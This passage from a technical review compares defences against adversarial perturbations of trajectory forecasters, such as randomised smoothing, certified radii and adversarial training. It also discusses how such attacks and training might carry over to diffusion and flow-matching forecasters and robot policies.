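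But averaging doesn't help a forecaster that is sensitive everywhere. If the forecaster f is linear, the noise averages out and the smoothed forecaster g equals f. The forecaster that extends the last two positions in a straight line is linear, so randomised smoothing would leave its 12.5-metre error unchanged. Adversarial training could reduce that error by shrinking the weights.

Schumann and colleagues tested the method in March 2026 with N = 20 on two forecasters, Trajectron++ (a CVAE) and ADAPT. They used data from rounD and from L-GAP, a set of left turns in a driving simulator. One version of the defence adds noise to the recorded positions. The other adds it to the car's controls, which keeps the noisy copies drivable. The attack also changes the controls, and it keeps the car's original manoeuvre possible.

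The table shows ADE in metres without and with smoothing. For each forecaster, it includes only the setting that the researchers single out as consistently helpful. In both settings, the noise corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 centimetres in position.

| Forecaster and data | Noise in | Clean | Attack, 0.25 m | Attack, 0.5 m | Attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
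| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 5.56 → 1.61 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.26 → 1.56 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The gains range from 1% to 72%. With smoothing, Trajectron++'s clean error on rounD nearly tripled, although according to the abstract smoothing improves robustness without compromising accuracy on clean data. The increase is small in absolute terms, about 20 centimetres, but no other setting kept the error below 0.30 metres.

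A poor choice of noise can make predictions much less accurate. Adding noise to positions made ADAPT worse on rounD at every noise level, with or without an attack. Strong noise in the controls more than doubled Trajectron++'s error under a 25-centimetre attack, from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

Schumann and colleagues also retrained the forecasters with one noisy copy of each history, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training. For Trajectron++ on rounD, retraining with noise in the controls lowered the error under a 1-metre attack to 1.10 metres, with a clean error of 0.38 metres. Retraining with noise is a low-compute alternative to adversarial training and is worth including in any new test of RobustTraj. It isn't reliable, though, since the same retraining made ADAPT slightly worse.

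### Were the attacks strong enough?

Schumann and colleagues don't describe an attack adapted to the smoothing, such as one that averages its gradients over many noisy copies.

Some results suggest that the attack wasn't suited to smoothed forecasters. With strong position noise, ADAPT's error on L-GAP fell from 6.58 metres on clean histories to 5.72 metres under the 1-metre attack. An attacker can always leave the history unchanged, so an effective attack should never reduce the error. Similarly, in the ADAPT row for L-GAP above, the 1-metre attack did less damage than the 25-centimetre one.

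Averaging can also lower the measured error without making the forecaster more robust. As written, the method averages the kth sampled future from each of the 20 copies. If these are independent random draws, averaging blends left turns and right turns into a path between them, which sampling was meant to prevent. It also reduces the random spread among the K averaged futures by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. If ADE is a mean over all K futures, as in the 2025 attack paper by Schumann and colleagues, this blending cannot make it worse, because the average of several forecasts is never further from the truth than those forecasts are on average. Reporting the spread of the forecasts before and after smoothing would show how much diversity was lost.

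### From averaging to a guarantee

With Gaussian noise, it's possible to prove how much an attack can change a smoothed forecaster. Suppose a fraction p of the noisy copies leads to forecasts with some property, such as an error below 2 metres. An attacker then moves the history by a total distance R, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in all its coordinates. The cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps the old one. The fraction with the property therefore cannot fall below

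$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for every perturbation of that size, including those that no attack algorithm would find. It also requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings.

Schumann and colleagues leave such guarantees to future work, but Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues had already used randomised smoothing to provide them for pedestrian forecasts in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024). Schumann and colleagues were therefore not the first to apply randomised smoothing to trajectory prediction, although they believe they were. Bahari and colleagues take the median of 100 noisy forecasts for each coordinate, which gave tighter bounds than the mean. Half the noisy forecasts lie below the median, so the formula above limits how far an attack can move it. When R equals σ, the median must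 stay between the original 16th and 84th percentiles.

With R set to 0.1 metres, smoothing raised the clean FDE of EqMotion, one of the three forecasters tested, only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but the worst FDE that the bounds allow is 2.07 metres. In 57% of cases, at least one neighbouring pedestrian was inside the region where the forecast could end up, compared with a collision rate of 10.6% for the forecasts themselves. A planner that avoided the whole region would often have no available path.

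The 2024 algorithm computes its bounds directly from the 100 forecasts without allowing for sampling error, so the guarantee is approximate. It cleans the noisy histories with a Wiener filter, a classical statistical method. For the version published in 2025, Bahari and colleagues designed a diffusion-based denoiser to reduce the loss of accuracy.

A guarantee doesn't make a forecaster robust. The median bound is exact for the straight-line forecaster, which multiplies the last two positions by 13 and −12. A perturbation of total length 0.1 metres can move the final position by 0.1 × √(13² + 12²), or about 1.8 metres, so the certificate would correctly show that the forecaster is fragile.

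### What TrajRS certifies

TrajRS, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues published in June 2026, turns the calculation around. It starts with a safety threshold s for the error and works out how large a perturbation the smoothed forecaster can tolerate. There are two definitions of a safe forecast:

- Robustness for the optimal prediction requires the best of k sampled futures to have an error of at most s.
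- Robustness for all possible predictions requires every sampled future to have an error of at most s. In practice, the algorithm accepts a noisy copy if it can show statistically that at least 99% of its futures meet the limit.

The algorithm counts how many noisy copies are safe and computes a cautious lower estimate p of the true fraction. As long as more than half of the copies remain safe, the verdict is still "safe". Setting the earlier formula equal to one half gives the certified radius:

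$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If p is 97.7%, for example, the radius is 2σ. Even if every copy is safe, a finite sample can't prove that p is 100%, so with 10,000 copies the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ.

For all possible predictions, the researchers used σ = 0.3 and 1,000 copies, which limits the certified radius to at most 0.73 metres. The table gives the certified radii, in metres, for one selected pedestrian.

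| Forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

AgentFormer's training encourages diverse futures, which makes it hard for all of them to be close to the truth. The larger thresholds are also very lenient. If a pedestrian walks at 1.3 metres per second for the 4.8 seconds of the forecast, predicting that she stands still gives an ADE of 3.4 metres, which counts as safe when s is 4.

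For the optimal prediction, the researchers tested 500 samples from each data set, with s set to 2 metres for the ETH/UCY pedestrian data. The share of samples with a certificate declined gradually as the radius grew to its ceiling. Up to that ceiling, it was higher than the share on which the original forecasters withstood a PGD attack. AgentFormer's clean best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.28 to 0.14 metres with the weakest noise but rose to 0.41 with the strongest, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to as much as 0.59. The improvements probably come from a clustering step that picks 20 representative futures from a pool of 200,000.

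The certificate compares forecasts with the true future, so a vehicle on the road can't compute it. It also guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies remain safe, which doesn't quite guarantee that the representative future given to the planner remains safe.

### Comparing the radii with half a metre

A certified radius limits the total movement of all the points, whereas the attacks in the RobustTraj experiments may move every coordinate by up to ε, which allows a total movement of up to ε√d over d coordinates. The TrajRS histories have eight points, or 16 coordinates, per pedestrian, so a half-metre attack on one pedestrian can reach a total of 2 metres and a 1-metre attack 4 metres. The radius of 0.73 metres therefore covers only attacks of up to 18 centimetres per coordinate. The 0.1-metre radius of Bahari and colleagues, spread over nine points, covers attacks of up to 2.4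 centimetres per coordinate.

The larger noise levels in TrajRS can certify against larger attacks. With σ = 1 metre, the ceiling is about 3.2 metres, so a certificate for the best of 20 futures could cover the half-metre attack but not the 1-metre one. A nuScenes history has only eight coordinates per car, so even the 1-metre attack on a single car has a total length of at most 2.8 metres. A certificate could in principle cover that attack if the forecaster remained accurate with that much noise. If the attack moved five cars at once, the total length could reach 6.3 metres, which is above the ceiling.

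### Costs, and the missing comparison

The table's results for RobustTraj and the filters come from AgentFormer on nuScenes, while the other results come from each study's own forecasters and data. The clean errors therefore allow only a rough comparison between methods.

| Defence | Guarantee | Extra training | Histories processed per forecast | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTraj | None | At least triples the work per step | 1 | +3% to +5% |
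| Train-time smoothing | None | None beyond ordinary training | 1 | +13% to +15% |
| Test-time smoothing | None | None | 1 | +29% to +30% |
| Randomised smoothing, Schumann and colleagues | None computed | None | 20 | −8% to +194% |
| Median smoothing, Bahari and colleagues | Region that contains the forecast | None | 100 | +2% to +8% (FDE) |
| TrajRS, optimal prediction | Error limit, if the true future is known | None | 10,000 | −50% to +181% |

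Adversarial training adds computation once, during training, while the averaging methods add it to every forecast. Bahari and colleagues process their 100 copies in less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. At that speed, 10,000 copies could take up to 10 seconds, twice the length of the forecast period.

No common benchmark covers all these methods. Cao and colleagues compared adversarial training with filters but not with randomised smoothing, and the three studies of randomised smoothing include no adversarially trained forecaster. AgentFormer appears in both the RobustTraj and the TrajRS experiments, but with cars in one and pedestrians in the other. Comparisons between systematic defences are even less explored than the defences themselves, which Schumann and colleagues called "largely unexplored".

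The methods can also be combined, because randomised smoothing works with any trained forecaster. Adversarial training could reduce the sensitivity that averaging does not remove. More of the noisy copies might then stay within the safety threshold, which would increase the certified radius. Running TrajRS on the ordinary and RobustTraj versions of AgentFormer, with the same nuScenes scenes and σ, would test this.

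## Can the method be carried over to diffusion and flow forecasters?

Most of RobustTraj should carry over, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no published study that adversarially trains a diffusion or flow-matching forecaster for road users. Cao and colleagues left "flow-based" models to future work. The two they name, R2P2 (2018) and PRECOG (2019), build a path point by point, computing each point as a predicted mean plus scaled noise. Setting that noise to zero would give a deterministic attack much like the one for CVAEs. Newer forecasters such as *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) use flow matching, which is harder to attack in this way. How RobustTraj would work on them can only be inferred, although experiments on images and robots support some of the steps.

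### From noise to a path

A diffusion forecaster learns to remove noise from futures. In training, an algorithm picks one of, say, 50 noise levels n at random and mixes the recorded future Y with Gaussian noise η:

$$Y_n = \sqrt{a_n}\,Y + \sqrt{1-a_n}\,\eta$$

The number aₙ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the future remains. A network called the denoiser receives Yₙ, the level n and the context encoding f(X), and estimates the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of this estimate:

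$$\mathcal{L}_{den}(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}_{n,\eta}\,\big\|\hat{\eta}(Y_n, n, f(X)) - \eta\big\|^2$$

To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise with the same dimensions as a path. At each of 50 steps, the denoiser estimates the noise in the current path, and the model removes a little of it. The history influences every step through f(X). Different starting noise leads to a different future, so the starting noise serves as the latent variable. The original sampler, DDPM, also adds fresh noise after each step. A later sampler, DDIM, can omit the fresh noise, in which case the forecast depends only on the history and the starting noise.

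Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. The network learns to predict the direction of the straight line from a noise vector to the recorded future:

$$Y_\tau = \tau Y + (1-\tau)\,\eta, \qquad \text{target velocity} = Y - \eta$$

To forecast, the model starts from noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until τ = 1. *PathFM* (2026), a general forecaster that predicts several quantities at once, generates the whole future this way.

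### Which noise should the attack use?

A deterministic sampler with fixed starting noise gives the attack a repeatable gradient. But no single noise vector is equivalent to the CVAE's mean. As in a cGAN, the starting noise has the same distribution in every scene, so the attack could only set it to zero, regardless of the history.

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. A car will end up either 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, and the forecaster gives the true outcome, the right turn, a probability of 51%. With a single coordinate, an ideal deterministic sampler keeps the noise values in order, so the lowest 49% lead to the left and the rest, including the median value of zero, lead to the right. If an attack lowers the probability of a right turn to 49%, zero leads to the left and the error of that one path jumps from 0 to 20 metres. Yet the chance that at least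 one of five random samples turns right falls only from 97.2% to 96.5%.

The zero-noise path can also miss a serious attack. Lowering the probability of a right turn from 90% to 60% makes left turns four times as likely but doesn't move this path, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

The attack could instead draw one random noise vector and use it for the whole search. The perturbation might then work only for that draw, which is the weakness of fixed randomness in image defences. Averaging over several fixed draws would help, but each draw requires another run of the sampler.

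### The cost of attacking through the sampler

If a forecaster uses 50 denoising steps, each PGD step needs 50 forward and backward passes through the denoiser. The attack could instead maximise the denoising loss at one random noise level, which takes one forward and backward pass per PGD step. This requires no sampling, because the recorded future is available in training and the algorithm can add noise to it directly.

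The counts below assume one noise draw per PGD step and a weight update on both the altered and the clean history. Ordinary training needs one pass.

| Inner attack, two PGD steps | Passes for the attack | Passes for the whole training step |
|---|---|---|
| Through a 50-step sampler | 100 | 102 |
| Through an 8-step sampler | 16 | 18 |
| One-step denoising loss | 2 | 4 |
| Context attack (encoder only) | 0 | 2 |

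Attacking through the sampler also requires storing the intermediate results of all 50 steps or recomputing them during the backward pass.

An experiment on robots suggests that the attack that needs less computation can also be the stronger one. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) altered the camera images given to a diffusion model that controls a robot arm. On a block-lifting task, they used 50 PGD steps to compare untargeted attacks, which are meant to cause any error, with targeted attacks, which are meant to make the model produce a particular wrong movement.

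| Attack | Time, untargeted | Robot's success rate | Time, targeted | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the DDPM sampler | 70 s | 100% | 67 s | 52% |
| Through an 8-step DDIM sampler | 6.5 s | 90% | 5.8 s | 24% |
| One-step denoising loss | 1.8 s | 62% | 1.3 s | 2% |

The untargeted attack through the full sampler took almost 40 times as long as the one-step attack and did no harm. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sampler's randomness weakened it, but they don't report a run with all the noise held fixed. The targeted one-step attack was by far the strongest. To attack a forecaster in the same way, an attacker would choose a wrong future, such as a lane change, and alter the history to push the denoiser's output towards it.

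### What the one-step loss may miss

The one-step loss is computed on noisy versions of the true future, so it doesn't measure how errors build up during sampling. An altered history may push the first few sampling steps towards the wrong manoeuvre, and the denoiser then has to work from points that the attack never tested.

It also gives little weight to the noisiest steps. An error in the estimated noise corresponds to an error in the implied future Ŷ according to

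$$\|\hat{\eta} - \eta\| = \sqrt{\frac{a_n}{1-a_n}}\;\|\hat{Y} - Y\|$$

At aₙ = 0.01, an error in the predicted future counts only a tenth as much as it does at aₙ = 0.5, or about a hundredth after squaring. Yet the sampler starts to determine whether the trajectory turns left or right during steps with such a small aₙ.

Tae and Lee's *DRIFT* (August 2026, unrelated to the image-defence paper of the same name) shows how much it can matter which step is attacked. They attacked π₀, a flow-matching model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements in ten steps. They optimised a small sticker on the robot's gripper to change the predicted velocity. Stickers designed against any one of the first six steps made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise do, while those designed against any one of the last four had almost no effect.

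If a forecaster behaved the same way, a PGD step at a random noise level would be wasted 40% of the time, and both steps of a two-step search would be wasted 16% of the time. Attacking more levels at once may not help. An attack on the first denoising step alone made the robot fail 99.8% of tasks, compared with 77.5% for the first three steps together and 79.7% for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, since those for the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions.

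The first step of a flow-matching model also offers a substitute for the CVAE's mean. Pure noise contains no information about the future, so the best velocity the network can predict there points from the noise to the average of all plausible futures. Adding the noise back gives that average:

$$\bar{Y}(X) = \eta + v(\eta,\, 0,\, f(X))$$

With an ideal network, the result is the same for every η. An attack could maximise the squared distance between this result and the true future, using one network pass per PGD step and hardly any randomness. In the example of the two turns, lowering the probability of a right turn from 90% to 60% moves the average from 8 metres right of centre to 2 metres right, so the change would affect the attack's objective, although it did not show up on the zero-noise path. Perturbations that spread the futures further apart without moving their average would still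 go undetected.

The choice of attack matters in testing too. An earlier attack on π₀'s final movements made it fail only 13% of tasks, and one on its image encoding made it fail only 25%. Tae and Lee conclude that π₀ had seemed robust largely because earlier attacks ignored the denoising process. A diffusion forecaster that resists only a one-step attack, or only an attack through the full sampler, might look robust for the same reason.

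### The regulariser and the clean loss

The feature-consistency regulariser compares two encodings of the history and doesn't involve the denoiser, so it works unchanged with any forecaster that has a separate encoder. The clean loss also carries over, with the denoising loss replacing the CVAE's or cGAN's loss on both the altered and the unaltered history.

Both denoising losses should use the same noise and noise level, so that any difference between them comes from the perturbation. *Bridge-WA* (2026), a method for training robots, does this with flow matching. It pairs clean images with altered ones, including some altered along the gradient of the action loss, and keeps the recorded actions as the target for both. It also penalises differences between the visual features of the paired images.

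Evidence on how much the encoder matters is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that their successful attacks moved the image encoding much further than random noise did, which supports penalising such movement. But in Tae and Lee's experiments, the attack on the encoding was weak even with a sticker of four times the area, and on π₀'s successor it made the robot fail only 1.5% of tasks. Their results are also a reason for caution about the context attack, although that attack worked well in training mini-AgentFormer. They may not carry over, however, because a sticker has to work in every scene, whereas the context attack can tailor its perturbation to each history.

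A diffusion forecaster could also learn to rely too little on the history. Its denoiser receives a noisy version of the true future, just as a CVAE's decoder receives a latent variable computed from that future. At low noise levels, the denoiser can do well without the history. At the highest levels, the history is its only source of information, so ignoring it would raise the loss. But the denoising loss gives these levels little weight, so the increase may do little to prevent this.

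### Adversarial training of image diffusion models

Adversarial training has already worked on image diffusion models, but for a different purpose. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to address a mismatch between training and sampling. The denoiser is trained on real images with added noise, but during sampling it receives its own earlier output, whose small errors can accumulate. Training on perturbed noisy images teaches the denoiser to tolerate these errors.

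For each batch, the algorithm draws a noise level and a noise vector, starts with a perturbation Δ of zero and repeats the following steps three or five times:

1. Add Δ to the noisy image and compute the denoising loss.
2. Move Δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, using the same backward pass.

Updating the weights during the search instead of after it made training 2.6 times as fast for the same number of weight updates, with similar or better results. The same shortcut could work for training a forecaster on perturbed histories.

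Wang and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The table gives results for small ImageNet images after further training of the same network.

| Further training | DDPM-type sampler, 5 steps | DDPM-type sampler, 50 steps | DDIM, 5 steps | DDIM, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
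| Ordinary | 78.87 | 5.26 | 60.32 | 5.48 |
| With random perturbations | 67.12 | 3.83 | 76.51 | 6.94 |
| Adversarial | 45.65 | 4.01 | 43.04 | 4.67 |

The largest gains came with five sampling steps, where each step is long and the errors are greatest. But on CIFAR-10 with five steps of the DDPM-type sampler, the method scored 37.15, slightly worse than the 36.91 from ordinary further training.

These gains don't imply that a forecaster would become more accurate on clean histories. When the algorithm perturbs a noisy image, it also changes the noise that the denoiser should predict:

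$$\text{target} = \eta + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1-a_n}}$$

This is exactly the noise that separates the perturbed sample from the original image, so every training example is still correct. But when a forecaster is trained adversarially, the true future stays fixed while the history changes, so the two may no longer match. Training against Δ would protect a forecaster from its own sampling errors, but not necessarily from a misleading history.

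### The nearest experiments

The closest published case comes from robotics. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used PGD to maximise π₀'s one-step flow-matching loss, and trained on both the perturbed and the clean examples. In a pilot study, this loss correlated at −0.95 with the robot's success rate, which supports using it in place of a full run of the sampler. The training, combined with a penalty for changing the robot's actions when its inputs change in harmless ways, raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points across 17 kinds of disturbance.

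However, the PGD attack perturbed the recorded actions, which are the model's output, so the target moved with the perturbation, as it does in the image experiments. Tae and Lee used their sticker to attack the published versions of π₀ and its successor, not a model trained by Guo and colleagues, so it isn't known whether this training would protect against it.

Zhang and colleagues included the diffusion model MID in their TrajRS experiments, but smoothed it instead of training it adversarially. Smoothing lowered MID's clean best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY from 0.27 metres to 0.21 or 0.22 at every noise level. On pedestrians filmed by drones, it raised the ADE from 5.87 pixels to between 5.94 and 8.56. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the original model with PGD, but don't explain how they computed gradients through its denoising steps. None of the four forecasters that Schumann and colleagues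 attacked with STEP is a diffusion model.

Token-based forecasters, which choose each movement from a fixed list much as a language model chooses words, would need a different inner attack. Their training loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded movements, which the network can compute without sampling, so the attack could maximise it directly. But if the model also converts the history into tokens, rounding each position to the nearest entry in a list blocks the gradient, and the attack would have to approximate the gradient or search without it. Guo and colleagues adapted their training to OpenVLA, a token-based robot model, and report a gain of 10.4 percentage points.
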